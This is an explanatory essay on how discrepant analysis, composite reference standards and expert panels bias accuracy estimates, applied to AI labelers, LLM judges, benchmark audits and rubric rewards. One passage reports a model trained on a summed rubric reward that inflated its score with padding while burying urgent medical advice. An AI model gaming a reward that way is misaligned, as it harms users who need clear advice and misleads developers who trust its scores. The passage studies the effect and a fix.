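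The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on specimens that discrepant analysis doesn't retest. Alonzo and Pepe calculated that if PCR had found 9 infections among the 294 double negatives, about 3 percent of them, EIA's sensitivity would have been 67 percent. Specificity would hardly change, and would still have been 98 percent even if half of the double negatives had been infected.

They also point out that discrepant analysis can never lower a new test's sensitivity or specificity below the figure measured against culture, because a ruling can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. This is true however bad the resolver is. If a laboratory had flipped a coin for each of the ten disputed specimens, it would have ruled for EIA five times on average. EIA's sensitivity would then have been about 94 percent, higher than when PCR resolved the disagreements.

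### How much accuracy rises

For comparisons between two answers, the size of the inflation is easy to derive. Every pair falls into one of four groups: both labelers are right (with share R), only the AI labeler is right (A), only the human is right (H), or both are wrong (W). The AI labeler's true accuracy is a = R + A, and the human's is h = R + H. With only two options, labelers who are both wrong must agree, so their pair never reaches the resolver. Discrepant analysis credits each labeler with every agreement (R + W) and with each dispute it wins. If the resolver is perfect:

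measured AI accuracy = R + W + A = a + W

measured human accuracy = R + W + H = h + W

Each figure is therefore too high by the share of pairs that both labelers get wrong. If their errors are independent, that share is (1 − a)(1 − h), or 0.15 × 0.25 = 3.75 percent in the example. The share can be much larger if the labelers tend to make the same mistakes.

| Pairs both get wrong | Pairs sent to the resolver | Measured AI accuracy (true: 85%) | Measured human accuracy (true: 75%) |
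|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% (independent errors) | 32.5% | 88.75% | 78.75% |
| 10% | 20% | 95% | 85% |
| 15% (the human repeats every AI error) | 10% | 100% | 90% |

The more errors the labelers share, the less work the resolver has and the better both labelers look. A short list of disagreements is thus no evidence that the final figures are sound. (On a scale with more than two options, two labelers can be wrong in different ways. The resolver sees those items, so only identical wrong answers inflate the result.)

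The measured gap between the labelers is still correct, because W cancels when one figure is subtracted from the other. In every row, the AI labeler is 10 points ahead, which is the true gap. But according to the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), a perfect resolver can reveal which of two tests is right more often, but not by how much. That seems too strict for overall accuracy, since the difference in percentage points is exact. The caution is justified for sensitivity and specificity. Calculating sensitivity requires the number of people who have the condition, and nobody knows how many of them both tests missed.

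An imperfect resolver can also distort the gap. Alonzo and Pepe single out the case in which the resolver tends to make the same errors as the new test, as a larger model from the AI labeler's family might. Suppose the human's and the AI labeler's errors are independent, but the resolver wrongly picks the AI's label on a third of the pairs that only the human got right. The AI labeler's measured accuracy is then 92.5 percent and the human's is 75 percent, so the AI's lead grows from 10 points to 17.5.

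### Three studies of AI accuracy

Radiologists have used the method to compare AI with their own reports. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI system for detecting pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung) on 3,316 chest scans from a Dutch university hospital. The AI and the original radiology reports agreed on 633 positive scans and 2,588 negative ones, and the researchers accepted these as correct. Two doctors reread the other 95, with a third to settle any disagreement. All three could see the radiologist's report and the AI's output. By this standard, the AI found 96.8 percent of the embolisms and the radiologists found 91.6 percent.

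The researchers acknowledge that they didn't recheck the agreements, and argue that shared errors would not have affected the comparison. If the rereading was sound, they are right that such errors wouldn't change which of the two did better, but the errors could still make the 96.8 percent figure inaccurate. The radiologists missed about 9 percent of the clots that the AI found. If they had also missed 9 percent of the clots that the AI overlooked, both would have missed only about two clots, and the figure would barely change.

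There is reason to expect more than two, though. Three quarters of the clots that only the AI or only the radiologists caught were in the smallest arteries, which suggests that the same scans were hard for both. If 1 percent of the double-negative scans contained a clot, the AI's sensitivity would be about 93 percent and the radiologists' about 88 percent.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to human labels of news summaries. The researchers had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check each summary for claims that the article doesn't support, and compared the results with the labels in two public datasets. In QAGS-C, which has 235 summaries, both models agreed with the human label on 194, and the researchers treated those labels as correct. Two researchers reread the other 41 while looking at the human label and both models'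 reasons. Gemini's measured accuracy rose from 87.7 to 96.2 percent, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0 to 90.2 percent.

The study's counts imply that the original human labels would score 90.6 percent against the new ones. Gemini appears to beat the benchmark's own annotators, and it may, but it was counted as correct on all 194 summaries that nobody reread. If all three labels are wrong on 10 of them, Gemini's accuracy is 92 percent. For SummEval, the larger dataset, the researchers reread the first 100 of 242 disputed summaries and assumed the other 142 would turn out the same way.

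When the two rereaders could not agree, a majority vote settled the label. The five votes were their own two, the original human label and the predictions of the two models under test. Because the labels are yes or no, the rereaders' votes cancel out, and the original label stands unless both models contradict it. The rereaders disagreed on 5 of the 41 QAGS-C summaries and 17 of the 100 from SummEval, so the vote decided at most that many labels. Even so, it let the models help set the standard they were measured against, which causes incorporation bias.

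Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, which compares a cheap AI judge called JEV with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Of 990 benchmark items, they rechecked all 108 where only one judge matched the benchmark's label, all 55 where neither did, and a sample of 20 where both did. One researcher labeled all 183 without seeing the benchmark's labels or the judges' verdicts. Claude Fable 5.1 then labeled the same items, and one of the authors decided the 39 where Claude and the researcher disagreed.

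On HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers, both judges disagreed with the benchmark's label on 26 items, and the human reviewers sided with the judges on 24 of them. With the corrected labels, JEV's accuracy on the 240 HaluEval items rose from 87.5 to 95.8 percent and GPT-6's from 86.7 to 98.3 percent, which put GPT-6 ahead. A study that looked only for disagreements between the two judges would have skipped all 26 items. On JudgeBench, a set of harder questions, the recheck confirmed the benchmark's verdict. The reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputes and with JEV on one, and left the rest undecided.

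The reviewers also checked 20 of the 827 items on which both judges matched the benchmark. They confirmed the benchmark's label on 18 and could not decide on the other two. Finding no clear errors is reassuring, but with only 20 items, the result is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with an error rate as high as 14 percent, which would mean more than 100 wrong labels among the 827. Only six of the 20 came from HaluEval. Li and colleagues say that their recheck is not a random audit, and they present the corrected accuracies as a sensitivity analysis.

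### Benchmark audits that start from failures

A failed benchmark item is a disagreement between the model and the benchmark, so an audit that rechecks only failures is a form of discrepant analysis. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes one such audit. The benchmark consists of real software problems and grades a model's fix by running tests on the code. The audit covered the 27.6 percent of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those, or at least 16 percent of the benchmark, had flawed tests that reject working solutions.

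This is strong evidence that some tests are too strict. But an audit of failures is unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because a model whose bad fix passes a lenient test has not failed. The research group Epoch AI warns that a model's code may pass the benchmark's tests and still introduce new bugs, so scores could also be too high. It estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the problems are invalid, which is well below 16 percent, and notes that the figure depends on how strictly reviewers define an error.

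OpenAI later audited a second benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the procedure. An automated screen flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined each one and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 flawed. Five software developers reviewed the same tasks and counted 249. Those totals are 27.4 and 34.1 percent of the whole benchmark, which implies about 730 tasks. Both percentages therefore count the roughly 440 unflagged tasks as sound. Reviewing even 50 of those, chosen at random, would have given some idea of how many broken tasks the screen missed.

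### Auditing the agreements

The remedy is to recheck some of the agreements as well. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by rechecking only the disagreements, even with a perfect resolver. It accepts a design in which the resolver rechecks every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. Each sampled agreement also represents agreements that weren't rechecked, so the evaluator weights it by the inverse of the *sampling fraction*, the share of all agreements that the resolver rechecked.

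With the 2,000 pairs from the start of the section, the calculation goes like this:

1. The labelers disagree on 650 pairs. The expert rules on all of them and finds the AI labeler right on 425 and the human on 225.
2. The labelers agree on 1,350 pairs. The evaluator draws 270 of these at random and mixes them in with the disputed pairs, so that the expert can't tell which is which. The expert finds the shared label right on 255 and wrong on 15.
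3. The sampling fraction is 270 / 1,350, or one in five, so each sampled pair counts five times. That gives an estimated 1,275 agreements that are right and 75 that are wrong.
4. The AI labeler's accuracy is (425 + 1,275) / 2,000 = 85 percent, and the human's is (225 + 1,275) / 2,000 = 75 percent.

Both figures are now correct, although a real sample would rarely contain exactly 15 errors, so real estimates would be slightly off. The weights are essential because disputed pairs make up most of the checked set but only a third of the full one. If the evaluator pooled the 920 checked pairs without weighting them, the AI labeler would appear to be right on 74 percent and the human on 52 percent.

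In this example, the 95 percent margin of error on each labeler's accuracy over the 2,000 pairs is about 1.7 points. Just to estimate the AI labeler's accuracy, the expert could do equally well by checking 920 pairs chosen at random from the full set. But checking every disagreement also corrects all 650 disputed labels and gives the exact difference between the two labelers' accuracies, which a random sample of 920 would estimate with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

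A very small audit gives erratic results. If the expert checked only 27 agreements, each would represent 50 pairs, and finding one more or one fewer error would change both accuracies by 2.5 points. The chlamydia data have the same weakness, with only 2 infections among the 294 double negatives. If a laboratory ran PCR on a random half of those specimens and counted each result twice, it would estimate EIA's sensitivity at 89, 83 or 77 percent, depending on whether the half contained none, one or both of the infections. Alonzo and Pepe calculated that testing half of the double negatives instead of all of them raises the standard error of the sensitivity by 15 percent, but barely reduces the precision of the specificity.

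Checking a sample of the agreements lets the evaluator estimate the shared errors, but it corrects only those in the sample. In the example, the expert corrects 15 of the 75 bad agreements, and about 60 stay in the training set. To catch more, the evaluator can sample some agreements at a higher rate, such as those on which the AI labeler was least confident. The accuracy estimates remain valid as long as every agreement has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the evaluator weights each sampled agreement by the inverse of that chance.

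All of this requires a resolver that is clearly better than both labelers. Developers who have only a third opinion of similar quality can follow the example of *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (Tai, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which compared a new test for respiratory infections with an established one on 1,482 specimens. An independent laboratory used a third test to recheck the specimens on which the first two disagreed, without knowing the earlier results. The paper reports the results of the recheck but leaves the original agreement figures unchanged, and it does not use the third test to decide which of the other two was wrong.

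## Combining several labels by a fixed rule

A developer with three labelers of similar quality has no one to serve as resolver, but can still choose a rule in advance for combining their three labels into one. The result is called a composite reference. Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues (2013), in *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, require the rule to give a final diagnosis for every possible pattern of results on the *components*, the tests being combined. Every patient gets the same components, whether or not the components agree with the test under study, so the rule also covers the cases of agreement that discrepant analysis does not recheck.

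Three rules are common. The *any* rule counts an item as positive if at least one component is positive, the *all* rule if every component is, and the *majority* rule if more than half are. Some studies give better components more weight. Naaktgeboren and colleagues cite a study of whether patients were taking a tuberculosis drug, which gave two points for a positive urine test and one for each of three weaker signs. Patients who reached three points were counted as taking the drug.

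The choice of rule can change a study's result even when the data stay the same. Naaktgeboren and colleagues illustrate this with a rapid test for trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection, in 100 patients who also had a culture and a microscope examination. Under the any rule, 44 patients count as infected, and the rapid test has a sensitivity of 89 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. Under the all rule, only 26 count as infected, and the test has a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 80 percent.

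### How the rules trade one error for another

Suppose *k* labelers with the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) check answers for false claims, and their errors are conditionally independent. The any rule misses a false claim only if every labeler misses it, and passes a sound answer only if every labeler passes it:

sensitivity of the any rule = 1 − (1 − Se)ᵏ

specificity of the any rule = Spᵏ

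With the AI labeler from the earlier example (60 percent sensitivity, 95 percent specificity) and others just like it, at 10 percent prevalence, the formulas give:

| Labelers under the any rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| 2 | 84% | 90% | 49% |
| 3 | 94% | 86% | 42% |
| 5 | 99% | 77% | 33% |

When one labeler's flag is enough, five labelers catch almost every false claim, but two in three of their flags are false alarms. The all rule requires every labeler to flag the claim. Its sensitivity is Seᵏ, so three labelers catch only 22 percent of false claims, but they almost never flag a sound answer.

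A majority vote of three labelers catches 65 percent of the false claims and passes 99.3 percent of the sound answers, which is better than one labeler on both counts. This works only if each labeler is right more than half the time on both false claims and sound answers. If each caught only 40 percent of the false claims, a majority of three would catch 35 percent.

### Testing a labeler against a composite

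A composite that works well as a filter can be a poor standard for measuring another labeler. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive the size of the distortion for several kinds of reference. If the new labeler's errors are independent of the composite's, the earlier formula for apparent sensitivity simplifies to:

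measured sensitivity = Se − (share of the composite's flags that are wrong) × (Se + Sp − 1)

Here Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of the labeler under test. The formula for specificity has the same form but uses the share of the composite's passes that are wrong. The next table applies both formulas to a fourth labeler, of the same quality as the first three, tested against a composite of those three.

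| Rule for the three components | False claims caught, of 100 | Sound answers flagged, of 900 | Measured sensitivity of the fourth labeler (true: 60%) | Measured specificity (true: 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 94 | 128 | 28% | 95% |
| Majority | 65 | 7 | 55% | 93% |
| All | 22 | fewer than 1 | 60% | 91% |

The any rule catches the most false claims but gives by far the worst estimate of sensitivity. Using one labeler alone would give 36 percent, so adding two more under this rule made the estimate worse. When positives are rare, the reference's false alarms cause most of the error in the estimate, as Chavoshi and colleagues found, so the all rule gives the best estimate even though it misses most false claims. But this holds only while errors are independent. If some false claims are obvious and others subtle, the all rule keeps mainly the obvious ones and overestimates the fourth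 labeler's sensitivity.

The labeler under test must also be left out of the composite. Alonzo and Pepe require this, and the FDA defines a reference standard as one that doesn't consider the new test's result. Including the labeler causes incorporation bias. It can never be scored as raising a false alarm under the any rule, because its own flag makes the item positive, and it can never be scored as missing anything under the all rule. Under a majority of three that includes its own vote, the labeler with 60 percent sensitivity appears to have 77 percent.

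Researchers comparing several tests can judge each one against a composite of the others. *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* ran four tests for chlamydia and gonorrhea on each specimen and judged each test by whether at least two of the other three were positive. Each test is then judged against a slightly different standard, so small differences between the tests mean little. By contrast, *Non-Invasive Cytology Brush PCR Diagnostic Testing in Mucosal Leishmaniasis* counted a patient as ill if any two of four tests were positive and then scored all four against that result, so each test helped set the standard used to judge it.

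### The medical dispute over composites

Naaktgeboren and colleagues favor composites mainly because anyone can see why a patient counted as ill, and another laboratory can apply the same rule. They advise researchers to fix the rule before the study, to choose components that measure different biological aspects of the disease, and to publish the new test's results for every combination of component results so that readers can try other rules. They warn that a component is useful only if it catches mistakes that the others make.

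Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) were much more skeptical in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*. They worked out the algebra of the any rule, using chlamydia testing as their example, and concluded that such a composite is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect reference only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the new test's.

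In *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018), Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues added that estimates based on composites vary with prevalence and that the rule ignores how uncertain each classification is. Four of the seven authors also co-wrote the 2013 article. One example in the 2018 paper is a rule from a South African study of children with symptoms of tuberculosis. It counts a child as having the disease if a culture, a microscope examination, a chest X-ray or a skin test is positive. This finds more cases than culture alone, but it gives a suspicious X-ray the same weight as a positive culture.

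Against the any-rule composite of the three labelers above, a perfect labeler's measured sensitivity equals the share of the composite's flags that are correct. That share is 6 percent at 1 percent prevalence, 42 percent at 10 percent and 87 percent at 50 percent. Two teams with identical labelers and the same rule would therefore get very different results if one used adversarial prompts and the other used ordinary traffic.

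A majority-style rule has the same problem. Manufacturers of chlamydia tests have used a rule that counts a person as infected if at least two of four comparison tests are positive, and the resulting figures appear in FDA-approved package inserts. Hadgu, Dendukuri and Wang (2012) simulated this method in *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis*. In one series of scenarios, none of the method's 95 percent confidence intervals for sensitivity or prevalence contained the true value.

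Researchers also disagree about which composite to use. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) found 21 studies that reported using one, and no two used the same one. The paper urges the field to adopt a single standard, but its own worked example shows that a standard composite could greatly underestimate a new test's sensitivity. The example assumes a new test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, and a composite that requires fever plus a positive result on either blood culture or a second test. If errors are independent, the new test appears to have 52.5 percent sensitivity and 85.2 percent specificity when judged against the composite. Judged against blood culture alone, which is assumed to miss half of all cases but give no false positives, it appears to have 80 percent sensitivity and 82.2 percent specificity.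 The composite improves the specificity estimate by 3 points but worsens the sensitivity estimate by more than 27.

*Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable* (MacLean, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) shows several of these problems in real data from a hospital in New Delhi. An earlier study there evaluated Xpert, a DNA test for tuberculosis, in patients who might have tuberculous meningitis. It reported a sensitivity of 33, 50, 70 or 100 percent, depending on how many positive results the composite required. MacLean and colleagues used a latent-class model and estimated the sensitivity at 53 percent, with an interval from 36 to 73 percent.

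The 100 percent figure is probably an artifact of selecting easy cases. In MacLean and colleagues' data, six patients were positive on all three of the other tests, and Xpert was positive for all six. Patients with many bacteria in the sample tend to be positive on every test, so a strict rule limits the evaluation of Xpert to the cases where it is least likely to fail. Leaving Xpert out of the composite prevents incorporation bias but does not prevent this selection of easy cases.

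The same hospital's data on tuberculosis of the membrane around the lungs show how a fixed rule loses information. Of 388 patients, 84 were positive only for a raised enzyme level, which other diseases can also cause. Requiring one positive result would classify all 84 as ill, while requiring two would classify them all as healthy. The latent-class model gave each a 33 percent chance of having the disease, which would mean about 28 cases. That estimate was quite uncertain, with an interval from 6 to 78 percent, and a fixed rule would not show this uncertainty.

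A crude rule can be sensible for deciding treatment, however. Among patients with suspected meningitis, 27 were positive on the enzyme test alone, and doctors treated 26 of them for tuberculosis even though the model's estimated probability of the disease was again only 33 percent. Untreated tuberculous meningitis is often fatal, so it makes sense to treat many patients who don't have it. That doesn't justify counting all 27 as true cases when researchers measure a test's accuracy.

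### When one objection is enough

A developer who removes a response from the training data whenever any human or AI labeler calls it harmful is using the any rule. This rule favors false alarms over misses, which is right if missing a harmful response is much worse than discarding a harmless one. In the example of false claims, going from one labeler to three catches 34 more false claims per 1,000 answers and wrongly flags 83 more sound answers. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Going from three to five catches only 5 more false claims and wrongly flags another 75 sound answers, so a miss would have to be at least 14 times as bad.

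A developer might well accept that ratio for instructions on making a weapon, since harmless responses are easy to replace, but probably not for minor factual slips. The calculation also assumes that the labelers' errors are independent. If the extra labelers mostly repeat the first one's mistakes, both the benefit and the drawback are smaller.

AI judges are often too lenient, so a rule that rejects feedback when only a minority of judges object can work better than a majority vote. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it and found about 7.5 percent of it invalid. Most judges accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback, and a majority vote caught 19.2 percent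 of the invalid feedback.

Jain and colleagues then rejected feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected. This caught 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. It also cut the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points. But the researchers needed human labels to find the best threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5 percent of the invalid feedback but rejected 16.2 percent of the valid feedback. The judges are old models, and newer ones may be less lenient.

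The study also shows that a rule has to specify how to treat missing labels. At first, 9.7 percent of the judges' verdicts were missing or unreadable. The majority rule accepted feedback only if eight judges approved it, so every missing verdict counted as an objection. The rule's largest error fell from 14.8 points to 4.8 after the researchers fixed most of these verdicts. The four-objection rule's error hardly changed, because that rule didn't count a missing verdict as an objection.

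### Votes over principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al.) drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison. A developer could instead ask the AI labeler about all 16 and combine the answers. Under a majority rule, a response that helps with a crime but is better on the other 15 principles would win by 15 votes to 1. A majority rule therefore tends to miss violations that only one principle covers. It suits principles that are different wordings of the same idea, because a single dissenting answer is then probably noise.

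If the principles cover different harms, breaking one of them can be enough to make a response bad, so the "any" rule is the natural choice, but it needs very accurate checks. If each of 16 checks wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless responses, independently of the others, 56 percent of harmless responses will fail at least one. To keep the total at 5 percent, each check could wrongly flag only about 0.3 percent.

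Even that may not be enough when most of the harms are rare. *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* describes a simulation of a medical panel that tests for 20 strains of a disease, each with 99.75 percent specificity. For most strains, the test still reported more cases than there were.

### Checklists as rewards

Developers increasingly train models with *rubrics*, lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one at a time. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria that the response meets. This sum works like a vote but gives a graded result, so several minor successes can offset a serious failure. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that a sum can also give the same reward to quite different patterns of verdicts.

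*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions with a summed rubric reward. An AI judge scored the model's answers on a benchmark of health conversations, before and after training, against two sets of criteria. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the benchmark's detailed criteria, which resemble the ones used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written about the most important decision in each case. Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66 and 94 percent of pairs.

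When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text. The researchers traced the problem to the reward by editing answers from the untrained model. Mentioning one more concrete item, without any analysis, raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

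They then grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. This is the all rule for approving an answer, which is equivalent to the any rule for objecting to one. Suppose a group contains a correct decision about urgency, which the model makes 30 percent of the time, and a reminder to drink fluids, which it can always add. With an equally weighted sum, the model always gets half of the group's reward for adding the reminder. Under the all rule, a model that always adds the reminder gets 30 percent of the reward on average, and it can raise that only by making the correct decision more often.

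Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with ProRubric scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Both scores were higher than with the summed reward, but the model still did much worse on the physicians' criteria than before training. A larger model showed the same pattern, scoring 45.8 on the physicians' criteria with ProRubric and 29.5 with the summed reward.

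Requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a group leads to more good answers being rejected, because one wrong failure by the judge is enough to deny credit. If a group has five criteria and the judge has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly failing an answer on each one, an answer that meets all five earns credit only 77 percent of the time. ProRubric partly avoids this by asking the judge for one verdict per group.

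Other pipelines apply a strict rule only to the most important criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall, and describes the essential ones as facts or safety checks whose omission invalidates the response. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria. This seems the most sensible compromise, since wrongly rejecting a response over style has no benefit but may be acceptable when safety is at stake.

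### Counting human and AI votes equally

Giving every human and AI labeler one vote works well only if the labelers are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If an AI labeler comparing pairs of answers is right 95 percent of the time, two people are each right 75 percent of the time, and all errors are independent, the majority is right on 92 percent of pairs, which is worse than the AI labeler alone. With one person at 75 percent and two AI labelers at 85 percent each, the majority is right on 91 percent of pairs if all errors are independent. If the two AI labelers always agree, the person's vote never matters and the majority is right on 85 percent. In practice, AI judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a majority vote of nine AI judges was right 72 percent of the time, well below the rate of about 94 percent predicted for independent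 errors.

For yes-or-no labels, a majority vote mainly protects against one unusually strict or lenient labeler. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) has three AI judges vote on each criterion of a rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7 percent of the criteria, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5 percent. Requiring all three judges to approve a criterion would give a pass rate of at most 41.7 percent, while requiring only one would give at least 63.5 percent. The choice between those two rules would therefore change the pass rate by at least 21.8 points. A majority is a reasonable choice here because a benchmark has no strong reason to prefer wrongly passing a criterion to wrongly failing one. Adding more judges may not help much, since *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that using more than three reduced bias only slightly further.

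A close vote is also weaker evidence than a unanimous one. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), panels of AI judges voted on whether code was correct. They wrongly rejected 7.5 percent of correct programs when the vote wasn't close and 33.7 percent when it was. A developer can store the split with the label, then give items decided 2–1 less weight in training or send them to an expert. Storing the split still leaves every vote counting equally, and fixing that requires an estimate of each labeler's accuracy.

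## Adjudication panels

A 2–1 vote records that one labeler objected, but not why. If that labeler noticed that an answer gives a dangerous dose of a drug and the other two missed it, a majority rule approves the answer. An adjudication panel, unlike a fixed rule, lets its members look up the dose, tell each other what they found and change their minds. But the panel's verdict can depend on who is on it, what they see and who speaks first.

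Diagnostic researchers rarely describe their expert panels in full. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies in which two or more experts weighed several test results to reach a diagnosis. In 83 percent of them, key information about the panel was incomplete.

### Setting up a panel

Of the 63 studies that gave the panel's size, 46 percent used two members and 29 percent used three. The largest panel had nine. Two members can't outvote each other, so a panel of two depends heavily on its procedure for breaking ties. The two people in the earlier example, each right on 75 percent of pairs, would disagree on 37.5 percent of pairs and need that procedure each time. Bertens and colleagues recommend an odd number of members if the panel votes. They also think three or fewer is low, since researchers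 convene panels for difficult diagnoses.

Panels have not grown much since. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* covers 318 studies from 2012 to 2022, in which the median panel had three members. In 63 percent of the studies, all members had the same expertise, which makes them more likely to overlook the same thing. In 31 percent of the studies, the test under study was a software tool, such as an AI system.

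Panel members also need the right evidence. Nearly all the panels that Bertens and colleagues reviewed worked from written summaries, and only nine studies also supplied original material such as X-ray images. A panel that reads a summary of a chatbot conversation can't catch anything the summary leaves out. Better evidence may matter as much as better credentials, because a panel with the source documents and an hour to read them can correct labelers who had neither, even if its members are no more skilled.

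Panel members can judge a case alone first or start by discussing it. Of the 81 studies, 24 had members judge alone first, 11 began with a group discussion and 46 did not report which. Judging alone first takes little extra effort and preserves information that is lost in discussion. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five specialists had to agree unanimously on each image, and the researchers kept no individual ratings, so nobody can now tell which diagnoses were obvious and which were disputed. In *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, the dataset contained only the final label for each head scan, so the researchers could not calculate how often the readers had agreed and had to test a range of assumed error rates instead.

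Only 36 percent of the 81 studies reported how the panel handled disagreements. Some panels talked until they agreed, while others called in another expert, asked for more information or took a vote. One study counted the disease as absent whenever the panel could not agree. Under that rule, a labeler that correctly flags the disease in one of these cases is marked as raising a false alarm.

The last choice is whether the panel sees the result of the test under study. Of the 53 studies that reported what, if anything, they withheld, 23 withheld that result and 21 showed the panel everything. Two used *staged unblinding*, in which the panel decides first without the result and then again with it.

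*The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) turns these choices into a list of 20 items that researchers should report. The items include whether the experts had access to the measure under test, whether each expert judged independently first, and how the panel settled disagreements, including any problems caused by power differences among its members. When the team applied the list to 30 studies from 2022 and 2023, the studies omitted an average of 33 percent of the items. Most didn't report how well the experts agreed or what training they had received.

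Those figures are probably too favorable. One researcher rated all 30 studies, and a second checked six of them, leaving the other 24 unchecked. After discussing their differences, they changed 19 percent of the first researcher's ratings on those six, mostly from "sufficient" to "insufficient."

LEADING sets no minimum standards, such as how many experts a panel needs. *Evaluating the performance of a video expert panel in assessing respiratory rate* notes that there is still no established guidance on how best to form and use a panel. The study also tested its panel's six members individually, and five performed well. A developer can do the same using items with known answers, and can check the whole panel by giving some items to a second panel. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, for example, two panels of three split the patients, but both panels assessed 20 of them so that the researchers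 could compare verdicts.

### How discussion changes the label

The best-known evidence that adjudication and voting give different answers comes from diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that doctors diagnose from photographs. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018), in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, compared the majority vote of ophthalmologists with a consensus that retinal specialists reached through discussion. The majority vote caught 83.8 percent of the cases that the specialists classed as moderate or worse. Of the 193 discrepancies, 36 percent involved missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. However, the specialists also had more training, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from discussion.

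*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the procedure. Three retina specialists labeled 6,904 photographs for three diseases without seeing the output of the AI system being tested. When they disagreed on an image, each looked at it again after seeing the others' first labels. If they still disagreed, a senior ophthalmologist decided the label.

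| Disease | Agreement among the three specialists (kappa) | Share of adjudicated positives that a majority of first labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.66 | 84.5% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.90 | 97.4% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 0.97 | 98.2% |

Adjudication made little difference for the two diseases on which the specialists already agreed. For macular degeneration, it reversed the majority's negative label on about 147 of the 949 images that were finally labeled positive. Unanimous labels stood without review, so exactly one of the three specialists must have flagged each of those 147 at first. When two specialists had flagged an image, the final label was nearly always positive.

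A likely explanation is that a lesion is easier to confirm than to find. Once a colleague has flagged an image, the others know to look harder. The same should hold for a false date or a broken line of code, which a second reader can check in a minute once someone points to it. But the pattern would look much the same if the specialists had become more willing to call a doubtful image positive after seeing a colleague do so. No independent test of the patients' eyes is available to show which explanation is right.

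Agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (2014), Handels, Wolfs and colleagues had three experts diagnose 11 patients with suspected dementia, first alone and then in a meeting where a facilitator encouraged them to argue until they agreed. Averaged over three questions, the share of cases on which all three gave the same answer rose from 52 to 94 percent, while their average confidence stayed at 85 percent.

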